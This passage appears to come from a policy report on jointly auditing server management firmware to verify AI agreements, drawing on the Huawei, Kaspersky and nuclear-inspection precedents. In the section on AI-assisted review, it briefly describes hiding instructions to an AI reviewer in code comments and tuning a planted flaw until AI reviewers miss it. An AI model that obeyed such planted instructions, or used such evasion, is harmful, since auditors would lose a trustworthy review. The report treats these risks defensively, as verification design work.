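Investigators can use upstream OpenBMC's change history to find who submitted the faulty lines and see what else that person changed. A decompiled image shows the flaw but usually not where it came from. Even a complete history may not show whether the flaw was deliberate, since honest developers also make mistakes.

Suppose a firmware image has 50 accidental flaws and one planted flaw that looks just like them. Without other evidence, an auditor who finds one of the 51 has about a 2% chance of having found the planted one. The auditor doesn't need to know which flaw was planted to protect the servers, because fixing all 51 would remove it. But if the review finds only 80% of the flaws, the planted one has a 20% chance of remaining. The real chance would probably be higher, because the attacker could test the flaw beforehand against the same AI models used in the review and keep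 changing it until they missed it.

The two states would therefore struggle to enforce a rule that banned only deliberate backdoors. A monitored state could call almost any flaw in its firmware a mistake, and the inspecting state could rarely prove otherwise. A more practical rule would require that every serious flaw be fixed by a set deadline, whether or not it was deliberate.

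## What happened when governments inspected a distrusted supplier's code or equipment?

Britain read Huawei's source code for about nine years before it could confirm that the code matched products in its telephone networks. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its code to foreign governments, but the United States banned its software anyway. In nuclear arms control, states have jointly designed measuring devices that both sides could trust, though no treaty has used them. None of these cases involved BMCs, but they raised many of the same problems that a joint audit of server firmware would.

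### Inspectors on Huawei's payroll

Huawei began supplying BT, Britain's largest telephone company, in the mid-2000s. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury to look for vulnerabilities in the products it sold in Britain. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances.

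Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the centre was only approaching full operation more than seven years after BT awarded the contract, according to the UK Government's reply (2013). The committee also saw a risk of Huawei "effectively policing themselves", as reported in ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013).

Kim Darroch, the government's National Security Adviser, reviewed the centre that December and left the staff on Huawei's payroll. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (UK Government, 2013), his summary of the review, explains that employees could get complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers, while outsiders would have been restricted by Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. Closed BMC firmware is also the work of several companies, so its inspectors could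 face the same obstacle, but open-source licences remove much of it.

As safeguards, Darroch recommended that the intelligence agency GCHQ take the lead in appointing senior staff and that an oversight board check the centre's independence and performance. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

The inspectors had unusually good access. Huawei was supposed to deliver any source code they requested within 30 days and any hardware within 12 weeks, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). In 2018 the centre moved to a new building, after British officials approved its security and Huawei's headquarters approved it for storing all of the company's source code. Ernst & Young checked every year that headquarters was not interfering. The centre had 38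 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. New recruits worked under escort until they passed the same vetting as members of the intelligence services, and a few failed.

### Matching Huawei's code to its products

In 2011, HCSEC tried for the first time to match Huawei's source code to its products and failed. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have supplied it since 2017.

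The inspectors then found that Huawei could not reliably get the same result when it built the same product twice. In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board had still concluded that the centre was providing assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated" (*Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, 2017). Its *Annual Report 2018* offered only "limited assurance", because nobody could trace the code that HCSEC had examined through to the software in British networks.

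| Board's report | Progress in matching source code to products | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One product, which no British operator had installed | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | Operators still could not use that version, and checks on other products were unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight product builds | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | Eight product builds, as planned | Progress on matching, but no overall improvement in the quality of the software |

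The centre investigated why the builds kept failing and found that Huawei's build computers contained leftover code from earlier products. Some of its tools were long out of date and gave results that varied from one run to the next. Components with the same version number could have different contents. HCSEC had described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. The inspectors eventually helped Huawei correct its build process because they could not check the products otherwise.

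Even the eight successes met a looser standard than reproducible builds require. HCSEC looked for a result equivalent, but not necessarily identical, to Huawei's official version, and expected Huawei to be able to explain any differences. That may be good enough for a customer, but two rival states would probably argue over every explanation, so they would do better to insist on identical files.

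The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian analysis, warned that much of HCSEC's testing might be irrelevant to the security of the products in use. That seems a little harsh, since a mistake in the source code Huawei supplied was probably in the installed version too, and Huawei fixed many of the flaws the centre reported. But the tests could not rule out a backdoor added only to the installed version.

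Even a perfect match would not have settled the matter, because the code itself was poor. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the inspectors found 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, drawn from four OpenSSL versions. A later version of the software had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In some places Huawei's developers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, which would mislead a reviewer who trusted the names. HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018.

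HCSEC also had too many versions to examine. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said all five came from one global product, but NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so HCSEC could not use inspections done in other countries. OpenBMC's forks could multiply an auditor's work in the same way.

Huawei (2019) announced that the board's 2019 report had confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. The report's narrower conclusion was that NCSC did not believe the defects HCSEC had found resulted from Chinese state interference. The inspectors could not match the source code to the products, so they could not establish that the products had no backdoors.

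Two states that planned to rely on OpenBMC could avoid the worst of this by proving, before they sign anything, that they can both build the same image. They would start in a much better position than HCSEC, since Yocto's developers already test whether their builds are reproducible. AI models could now read Huawei's code far faster than 38 people, but they could not have supplied the missing files or cleaned up Huawei's build computers.

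The states would also need a rule on who learns about a flaw first. HCSEC normally told NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 it withheld the details of a nationally significant vulnerability from Huawei while Britain dealt with the risk.

Britain's task was easier in one respect than an inspecting state's would be, because BT and the other operators wanted the inspections to succeed. HCSEC did not have to worry that they would replace approved software afterwards.

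### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the British government decided that Huawei could stay in parts of the country's networks, within limits and as long as HCSEC continued its work. American trade sanctions then led the government to reverse that decision, so HCSEC's findings were not the only reason Britain removed Huawei.

In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. HCSEC legally belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so the sanctions covered the inspectors too and delayed some of their tools and equipment. On 15 May 2020, the United States also restricted the supply of chips that Huawei had designed with American software or that factories made with American machines.

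NCSC thought Huawei might no longer be able to send its products and designs to HCSEC for inspection without breaking American law. Huawei would also have to redesign its equipment around other companies' chips, or develop new chips with new and untested tools. HCSEC's findings about Huawei's software engineering gave NCSC little confidence that the company could make such changes safely. NCSC expected that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, and advised operators not to use it for 5G.

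On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and remove what they had by the end of 2027. NCSC had advised against removing all of Huawei's equipment from fixed and mobile networks, because replacing so much in a hurry would be riskier than keeping it. It also wanted operators to be able to keep buying Huawei's fibre broadband equipment for a short period, since only one other large supplier was available.

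HCSEC stayed open, and in November 2020 Huawei transferred it to a separate company that was not on the American list, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. The public has learned little about its work since then. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that a minister had decided not to publish the next report, although the inspectors were still working in Banbury.

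A third country had nearly stopped an inspection that both Britain and Huawei wanted to continue. The same could happen to an audit of AI servers, which depend heavily on American chips and design software. If the United States were one of the two states in an agreement, it could even stop the other's audit on purpose. The agreement should therefore exempt the auditors' laboratories, and the samples and documents they need, from trade sanctions. It should also settle in advance what happens to the servers if an audit stops.

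Britain's final remedy was to switch suppliers, which may not be possible for BMCs. Britain had two other large suppliers of mobile equipment and still gave operators seven years to make the change. ASPEED's chips dominate the BMC market, so a state that lost confidence in them would find it hard to replace them quickly.

### Kaspersky and Microsoft show their code

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, which ordered federal agencies to find and remove Kaspersky's antivirus software. The department was worried that the software had wide access to the computers it protected, and that Russian law could compel the company to help Russian intelligence. Kaspersky responded in October by offering its source code for inspection under a Global Transparency Initiative. It opened its first transparency centre in Zurich a year later, and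 then more on several continents.

The centres offer three levels of review. The "blue" level is a briefing on how Kaspersky develops and protects its software. At the "red" and "black" levels, visitors examine the most important parts of the source code with Kaspersky's experts present. Visitors must read the code on Kaspersky's premises and cannot take a copy, but they can ask to compile it and compare the result with the software that customers receive. In principle, this allows more than HCSEC could do for most of its existence, but a visit lasts days, while HCSEC's staff worked on Huawei's products all year.

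None of this persuaded the United States. In December 2017 Congress wrote a ban on federal use of Kaspersky's products into law. In June 2024 the Commerce Department concluded that only a complete ban would deal with the risk. It banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to anyone in the country, and from sending updates to existing American customers after 29 September.

The department's reasoning rested mostly on Russia's legal power over Kaspersky and on what antivirus software can do, rather than on the code that visitors could read in Zurich. Antivirus software can examine almost any file on a computer and send suspicious ones to its maker. It also receives updates many times a day, and Kaspersky could use one to install something harmful or could withhold updates that a customer needed. Reviewing existing source code does not show what a later update will contain.

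The same objection applies to BMC firmware if a foreign vendor keeps control of the signing key and the update channel. But BMC firmware doesn't need daily releases, and it doesn't need to send files to its maker. Two states would therefore have time to examine and jointly sign each image, which would be too slow for antivirus software.

Microsoft has shown Windows source code to governments since 2003 through its Government Security Program. Russia and China were among the first to join. Microsoft decides which governments may take part and which code they see. Officials can view the code remotely or at Microsoft's transparency centres, in places including Redmond, Brussels, Singapore and Beijing. Microsoft promotes the centres as places to inspect and analyse source code under controlled conditions. It puts much less emphasis than Kaspersky on letting visitors compile the code and compare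 the result with a copy of Windows from one of their own computers. Without that comparison, a government cannot tell whether the code it read is the code it runs, which was HCSEC's original problem.

Access to the code did not lead China's government to trust Windows. In May 2014, after 11 years in the programme, it excluded Windows 8 from its purchases of new computers. Microsoft then set up a joint venture with a Chinese state-owned company and in 2017 announced a special edition of Windows 10 that let Chinese government officials remove unwanted features, control updates and use their own encryption. China had asked for control of the software as well as access to its code, and a state that buys foreign AI servers would probably ask for both too.

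In both companies' programmes, the main weakness is that the owner of the code sets the conditions for inspection. A public project such as OpenBMC avoids this problem. The Kaspersky case suggests that even public code would not satisfy a government that objects to the people behind the updates.

### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Unlike software inspectors, arms-control inspectors are not allowed to see the evidence. An inspector could confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring the radiation it gives off, but a full measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Engineers have therefore developed information barriers, in which a detector measures the object, electronics inside a closed box analyse the result, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

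The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, under the Trilateral Initiative, so that the IAEA could check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The devices would test a few simple properties, such as whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. A Russian prototype had one mode for harmless samples, which displayed its full measurements so that inspectors could see that it worked, and another for secret objects, which showed only the lights.

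Britain and Norway began a similar project, the UK–Norway Initiative, in 2007. They swapped roles for an exercise in 2009. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the owner of a warhead, and British experts played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt took the place of plutonium, so neither country put real secrets at risk. They also jointly designed and built an information barrier, using simple electronics that both could understand.

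Such a device has to pass two checks. The warhead's owner checks that it leaks no secrets, for example through a hidden memory or radio transmitter. The inspector checks that its results are accurate and that the owner can't turn it green with a concealed switch. Arms-control specialists call the owner's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. "Authentication" has a different meaning when applied to firmware signatures.

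Satisfying both sides with a single device is hard, because whoever handles it last could alter it. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the warhead's owner won't let the inspector take it away for examination, since it might contain secret data.

The usual solution is to build several identical devices and choose one at random. Suppose the owner supplies ten. The inspector picks one to use on the warhead and takes the other nine, which have never been near anything secret, to a laboratory. If the owner has rigged one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it on the warhead; otherwise it goes to the laboratory. If the owner has rigged two or more, the laboratory is certain to receive at least one. The owner keeps the device that measured the warhead, so no secrets leave the site.

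This works only if the laboratory can recognise a rigged device and the inspector can guard the chosen device until the measurement. When the inspector supplies the devices, the owner instead makes the random choice and takes the spares apart to look for hidden transmitters.

The distinction between the two checks applies almost unchanged to servers. The monitored state would look for leaks and sabotage, and the inspecting state for false reports. A laboratory that looked only for ways an outsider could break into the BMC would do most of the monitored state's check but very little of the inspecting state's.

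Random selection would be useful for hardware, such as DC-SCM cards. Inspectors could randomly choose which cards from a delivery go into the servers and which go to each state's laboratory. Random selection adds nothing for firmware images, because the states can compare their hashes, and it offers no protection after installation.

An information barrier is also far simpler than a BMC. It makes one kind of measurement, has no network connection and gives a yes or no answer. It can stay in a sealed box most of the time and doesn't need urgent security fixes. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built one around the 6502, a processor from 1975, partly because the chip's makers could not have planned to sabotage a device that nobody had yet thought of. OpenBMC could not run on such a chip, and a BMC that did only as much as an information barrier could not manage a server.

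Even with these simpler machines, progress has been slow. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without the IAEA checking any weapons material under it. The engineers had prototypes and a draft legal agreement by then, but Russia and the United States never agreed to use them.

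## How could rival states audit management firmware together?

Two rival states could audit BMC firmware by separately reviewing and building the same source code, jointly signing the result, and checking randomly chosen servers. Nobody appears to have published such a procedure. Researchers have written at length about how states could verify AI agreements, but most of their proposals focus on AI chips and the networks between them.

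### The BMC in proposals for verifying AI agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers", or ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two rely on equipment attached from outside: taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power consumption. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. A full version of any one layer could be enough, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

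Baker and colleagues also set out four tasks for securing the equipment involved: disclosing its design, confirming that the disclosed design is the one in use, testing it for flaws, and fixing them. They apply these tasks to applications, operating systems, hypervisors (programs that keep several operating systems apart on one machine), firmware and hardware. BMC firmware would come under "firmware", but their list has no separate entry for management controllers. This omission could weaken the on-chip layer, which depends on secure boot, because a hostile BMC may be able to turn off the host's secure boot.

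*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most of the technical verification methods it surveys need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. This supports reading BMC flash chips on site now instead of waiting until every controller supports attestation.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that both states must be able to verify the hardware and code that an inspection depends on. They advise treating any hardware near a computer as a possible route for an attack, which would include a BMC. Engineers from the two states could develop the inspection technology together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or develop it in public and offer large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. OpenBMC is already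 public, so states could start paying such rewards without first agreeing on a new design.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is the proposal that deals most directly with the BMC. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which checks how the chip is used. It calls for the design to be "fully open source and auditable" so that every party can trust it. A technical companion, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers replacing a server's BMC, or the DC-SCM card that carries it, with a version that also acts as the guarantee processor. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks use a slightly smaller card with the same electrical connections.

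A replacement card would be relatively easy to fit, and it could already read the board's power consumption. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that the card is not on the main path for data, so an attacker might find it easier to feed it false readings. The servers would still need firmware for the BMC's ordinary work, and the states would have to audit that too.

More recent work does not seem to have filled the gap. A table in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, including the three broad reports above, into categories such as on-site inspectors, cameras and limits on network speed. Management firmware is not a category. The nearest is firmware-based licensing, which appears in three of the proposals and would stop an AI chip from working without a current licence. The categories are broad, so a proposal could mention BMCs without the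 table showing it.

### The steps of a joint audit

Most of the necessary steps have some precedent, but no two rival states have carried out the whole sequence on a server.

| Step | Status | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| List every controller | Done before, for other equipment | Arms inspectors compare declared equipment with what they find on site |
| Agree on one source version | Done in part | Developers who repeat a build fix its exact source, but not with a rival state |
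| Review it separately | Done in part | HCSEC and S.A.F.E. laboratories read a supplier's code, each for one side |
| Build it separately and compare hashes | Done in part | Engineers do this for other software, but apparently not for a complete OpenBMC image |
| Sign jointly | Untried between rival states | Some devices can require a vendor's and an owner's signatures |
| Install | Done in part | Companies install their own OpenBMC builds without foreign inspectors |
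| Check a sample of machines | Done in part | Researchers have read individual BMCs' flash chips |
| Handle updates | Untried between rival states | HCSEC reviewed new versions, but had no say over their release |

The audit would start with a list of every controller, because inspectors cannot check one they don't know about. A single GB200 rack may contain about 60. The operator would declare each controller's location, chip, firmware and signing-key holder, and the list would cover power controllers and programmable logic as well as BMCs. Inspectors would then open randomly chosen racks and look for anything missing from the list. Harack and colleagues point out that proving something is absent requires an exhaustive search, which becomes harder as devices shrink. A site full of identical racks would therefore be much easier to audit than one with a mixture of servers.

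The two states would next agree on the exact source to audit: a commit, every layer added to it, the build tools, and the compiled files that neither side can read. Each should keep its own copy of every downloaded archive, so that later rebuilds don't depend on a website in the other country. Singh reports that every separate image at NVIDIA needed its own build, tests and release. In a joint audit, each image would also need two reviews. NVIDIA's single image for many hardware variants would save much of this work if the company let both states read its private code.

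Each review team would concentrate on what its own state fears, whether sabotage or false reports. *Mjolnir*, a system for finding flaws with AI, shows how each could direct its search. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, tested it on open code for roots of trust, including Caliptra and OpenTitan. The review works in stages:

1. Engineers write a threat model of at most 90 lines, which lists what the device must protect and where it should not trust its inputs.
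2. AI agents read the source files and suggest flaws.
3. Another agent tries to reject each suggestion.
4. For each flaw that survives, an agent writes a test that demonstrates it in the project's own test system, without changing the code under examination.

The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown flaws. The last stage would be especially useful to rival states, because one team could give the other a test with each finding, which the other could run instead of taking its rival's word.

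A single review would not be enough. When MacDonald and colleagues ran the system five times with the same model, 16 of the 25 issues they compared appeared in only one run. They also tested the system on 34 known flaws that developers had fixed after the models' training data ended. It found 17 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and ten with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Flash, the agents spotted 18, but the system's reviewers wrongly dismissed eight of them.

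MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains nothing written to manipulate the AI reviewer. Two rival states couldn't assume this, since a hostile contributor could put instructions to the reviewer in a comment. Each team could run the review once with comments and once without, but it would also have to check names and messages for hidden instructions.

Before exchanging findings, each team could send the other a hash of its complete list of flaws. If either team added or removed a flaw after seeing the other's list, its hash would no longer match. The teams would agree on corrections, build the corrected source separately, and sign the image only if the hashes of their two builds matched.

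Inspectors should attend the first installation. An infected BMC can fake a firmware update, as iLOBleed did, so an engineer should write the approved image directly to the flash chip. Doing this for thousands of existing servers would be slow, but replaceable cards could receive the image before delivery. On the same visit, inspectors could record each device's public key, check for unused key slots, and seal the card. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be busiest at this stage. Inspectors would return when the operator changed equipment, at random times, or when the inspecting state demanded a visit.

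Between visits, the inspecting state could request attestation at unpredictable times and require a quick answer. This would make it harder for an operator to run altered firmware and restore the approved version just before a check. Harack and colleagues also suggest signed responses every few seconds to show that a device is still working with its original keys. A missing response would not prove cheating, since hardware in AI data centres often fails.

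### How many machines would inspectors need to check?

Suppose that a share *p* of the BMCs in a large fleet has altered firmware, and that inspectors check *n* of them at random. The chance that every BMC they check is unaltered is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

`chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

The number of checks they need rises steeply as the altered share falls:

| Share of BMCs altered | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
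|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The size of the fleet makes little difference. If 100 of 10,000 BMCs had altered firmware, inspectors who never checked the same one twice would need about 294 checks instead of 299. With a million BMCs and the same 1% altered, they would need 299.

These figures assume that every check recognises altered firmware. If inspectors missed one altered BMC in five, they would need 373 checks at the 1% level. They would also need a complete list of BMCs, since a controller that the operator had hidden could not be sampled.

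The choice of machines has to be random, and neither state should control it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin-flip procedure designed for network equipment that would also suit this purpose. Each state picks a secret number and commits to it, for example by sending the other state a hash of the number. After both commitments arrive, the states reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can choose its number in response to the other's, so neither can steer the result. The states could then use the combined number to select the machines.

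Timing matters more for firmware than for most things that arms inspectors examine, because an operator with an hour's notice could remotely restore the approved image on every selected BMC. The states should therefore reveal their numbers only once the inspectors are on site and have disconnected the management network. They would also have to block the route through the host, for example by immediately cutting power to the selected servers.

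Checking whole racks would be more convenient but far less effective. If the operator had put all the altered BMCs in 1% of the racks, checking 11 GB200 racks would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. Those racks contain 297 trays, at 27 each, which would be almost enough to find alterations at the 1% level if the trays were picked individually at random. Inspectors would do better to check one or two trays in each of several hundred racks.

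Suppose a team takes half an hour to shut down a server, read its flash chip and restart it. Ten teams working eight hours a day could make 299 checks in two days, but 2,995 would take them nearly four working weeks. The inspecting state could also spread the checks out. If 1% of the servers had altered firmware, making 100 checks a month would give it roughly a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within three months, provided that the operator left the altered firmware in place.

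Whether 1% is a suitable target depends on what the cheating state wants. A large secret training run would need many servers, so sampling should work well against it if they all had altered BMCs. Stealing data might take only one altered BMC. Harack and colleagues warn that inspecting samples cannot protect a system if a single modified device is enough to breach it. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered BMC among 10,000, inspectors would have to check 9,500.

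The same difficulty affects checks at the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest extensive tests on perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices. Testing at that rate would probably miss an alteration made to only 100 devices.

Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as an interrupted update. If one BMC in 1,000 had such a fault, inspectors making 2,995 checks would expect to find about three. The states would need to agree beforehand that the operator may not repair or wipe a suspect machine until engineers from both sides have examined it.

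### Designs that need less trust

An audit tries to establish that a BMC deserves trust. Other designs try to limit the damage if it doesn't.

One option is a replaceable card with a management chip from each state. Aarne and Petrie describe the general idea for flexHEG devices. Two chips, one from each bloc of countries, follow the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A false report would then need the same backdoor in both chips. Countries outside the two blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs were not working together.

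Applied to BMCs, this would protect against a dishonest chipmaker. But if both chips ran the same OpenBMC image, a flaw in that image would affect both, so the states would still need to audit the code. The chips would also read temperatures at slightly different moments, so their readings would rarely match exactly. Engineers would have to allow small differences, which an attacker could exploit. If a power controller sent both chips the same false reading, comparing the chips would not reveal it.

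A lock also lets each state sabotage the server, since a mismatched output from its chip could shut the server down. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several processors may increase this risk. With three chips, two could outvote the third, but the states would need a third supplier that both accept. They would also have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with nested enclosures from different blocs.

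Another design records everything that passes between administrators and the BMCs. Cankaya and colleagues have proposed a gateway for the main connection between an AI data centre and the outside world, and the states could put a similar one on the management network. It would work roughly like this:

1. The gateway receives each message and rewrites the parts of its address information that could carry a hidden signal. It then releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
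2. It calculates hashes of the messages' contents and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state.
3. An optical splitter gives the monitored state a copy of that transmission, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The monitored state stores the messages. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes, and the monitored state has to produce the matching messages in a protected facility.

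Neither state has to trust a processor that the other controls, because each can watch what the other's equipment sends. Harack and colleagues suggest a simpler version in which two or three separately designed devices record the same traffic and raise an alarm if their records differ.

A gateway on the management network would record an unapproved firmware update or a remote command to restart a server. It would not record commands the host sent to the BMC inside the machine, or anything malicious firmware did on its own. If the messages were encrypted, the monitored state would have to keep the keys with the recorded messages.

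An attacker could also use BMC readings to leak data. Cankaya and colleagues list GPU temperatures, fan speeds and power measurements, all of which a BMC reports, among the data that nobody can verify afterwards and that rules would therefore have to limit. If each BMC sent 100 readings a minute and an attacker could choose the last binary digit of each, one BMC could leak about 18 kilobytes a day, and 10,000 could leak about 180 megabytes. The states could reduce the leakage by rounding the readings and sending them less often.

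The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, but they say the complete system needs testing. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A management network carries far less data than a data centre's main connection, so it might be a good place for a first trial.

Separate sensors could make many of the BMC's reports unnecessary. For example, the inspecting state could measure a server's power use with its own meter on the cable instead of relying on the BMC's figure. Baker and colleagues propose comparing such measurements with the work the operator declared, to check whether it had declared all its computing. Harack and colleagues add that a cheating operator would have to falsify every sensor's readings consistently, which becomes harder with more independent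 sensors.

The monitored state would have to examine these sensors too, because power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal some of the data a GPU is processing. Averages over longer periods don't carry the same risk. Interpreting the readings may be the larger obstacle. Baker and colleagues say nobody has yet solved the technical problems of estimating a cluster's work from outside measurements, and that the analysis would probably need a separate cluster that the inspecting state trusts.

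Sensors help the inspecting state much more than the monitored state. They could record the loss of power if a foreign BMC switched off a data centre, but they couldn't prevent it. If the inspecting state got its measurements from sensors, the firmware audit would mainly protect the monitored state against sabotage, and the inspecting state could accept a less thorough check of each BMC.

### Reviewers who keep flaws for their own spies

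A review team might find a serious flaw and tell its own intelligence service instead of the other state. Sending a hash of the findings would not prevent this, because the team could omit the flaw before hashing them. Aarne and Petrie mention a related suspicion, that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. With OpenBMC, an agency could keep quiet about an accidental flaw instead of having to plant one.

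Both the United States and China have rules that could hinder full disclosure. Under the American Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in 2017, agencies can decide to keep a flaw secret for intelligence or military purposes. Chinese regulations that took effect in September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. They also forbid sharing information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. A Chinese team might therefore break the law by telling its American counterparts what it had found. An agreement would need to exempt the audit's findings from both sets of rules.

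Neither state could be sure that the other respected such an exemption. Requiring both to run the audited firmware in their own data centres would help, because a state that hid a flaw would also expose its own servers. An agency could secretly protect its own machines, but doing so across thousands of servers might attract attention.

The other team offers better protection, because it may well find the hidden flaw itself. AI models tend to find the same flaws, which is a drawback when auditors estimate how many remain, but here it makes the other team more likely to find the hidden one.

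### Operators' secrets and urgent patches

Operators would have legitimate reasons to restrict an audit, because a BMC's flash chip can hold keys, and private code can reveal unannounced products. Inspectors could avoid seeing this information by using a comparison device that both states had examined. The device would read the chip, compare its contents with the approved parts and the list of permitted changes, and show only whether they matched, like the information barriers used in nuclear inspections.

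Private code is harder to audit. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states could emulate an approved startup together in a protected computing environment and record the resulting hashes. The inspecting state would then have trustworthy reference values without reading the private code. But it wouldn't know what the code did, and a private BMC program could contain a function that falsifies reports. Operators could reasonably keep their AI models secret, but an agreement should probably ban private code from the BMC.

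Joint review could also delay security fixes. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices might have to install new firmware about every three months or stop working. If a joint review took six months, two newer versions would be due by the time the states approved one. Reviewing each change as it arrived would shorten the delay. Mjolnir has already scanned more than 800 proposed changes to three root-of-trust projects in four months.

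The states could also update the firmware less often. They might approve a full version once a year and accept only security fixes in between, so that each of those reviews covered perhaps a few dozen lines. OpenBMC's developers put their fixes into the current code, which changes constantly, so someone would have to adapt each fix to the approved version and both states would have to check the result. Administrators would wait longer for new features, but this seems acceptable for firmware whose main job is to manage servers reliably.

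### Sanctions on contributors

Even when code is public, some people may be barred from helping to write it. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen people associated with Russia from the official list of Linux kernel maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision. Another maintainer, James Bottomley, later explained that people whose employers were under certain American sanctions could not remain on the list.

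The kernel's licence still let the removed maintainers read, use and change the code, but they no longer had an official role in deciding what went into it. The same could happen to engineers from a monitored state who worked on OpenBMC, which contains the Linux kernel and belongs to the same American foundation. If they found a flaw and wrote a fix, the project's lawyers might advise against accepting it.

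Export rules could obstruct the exchange of findings more than the sharing of code. American rules generally exempt published source code, but a confidential report about an unfixed flaw is not published. Sending one to engineers at a sanctioned company might require a licence, and waiting for it could leave servers unprotected. Given Britain's experience with Huawei, auditors' laboratories would need an exemption, which should also cover contributors and private flaw reports.

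If the project still could not accept one side's work, the two states could maintain their own fork under the neutral body that holds the third signing key. Engineers from both countries could then contribute on equal terms. But they would have to review every upstream fix and copy it into the fork, and each delay would leave the monitored servers with a flaw visible to anyone in the public code.
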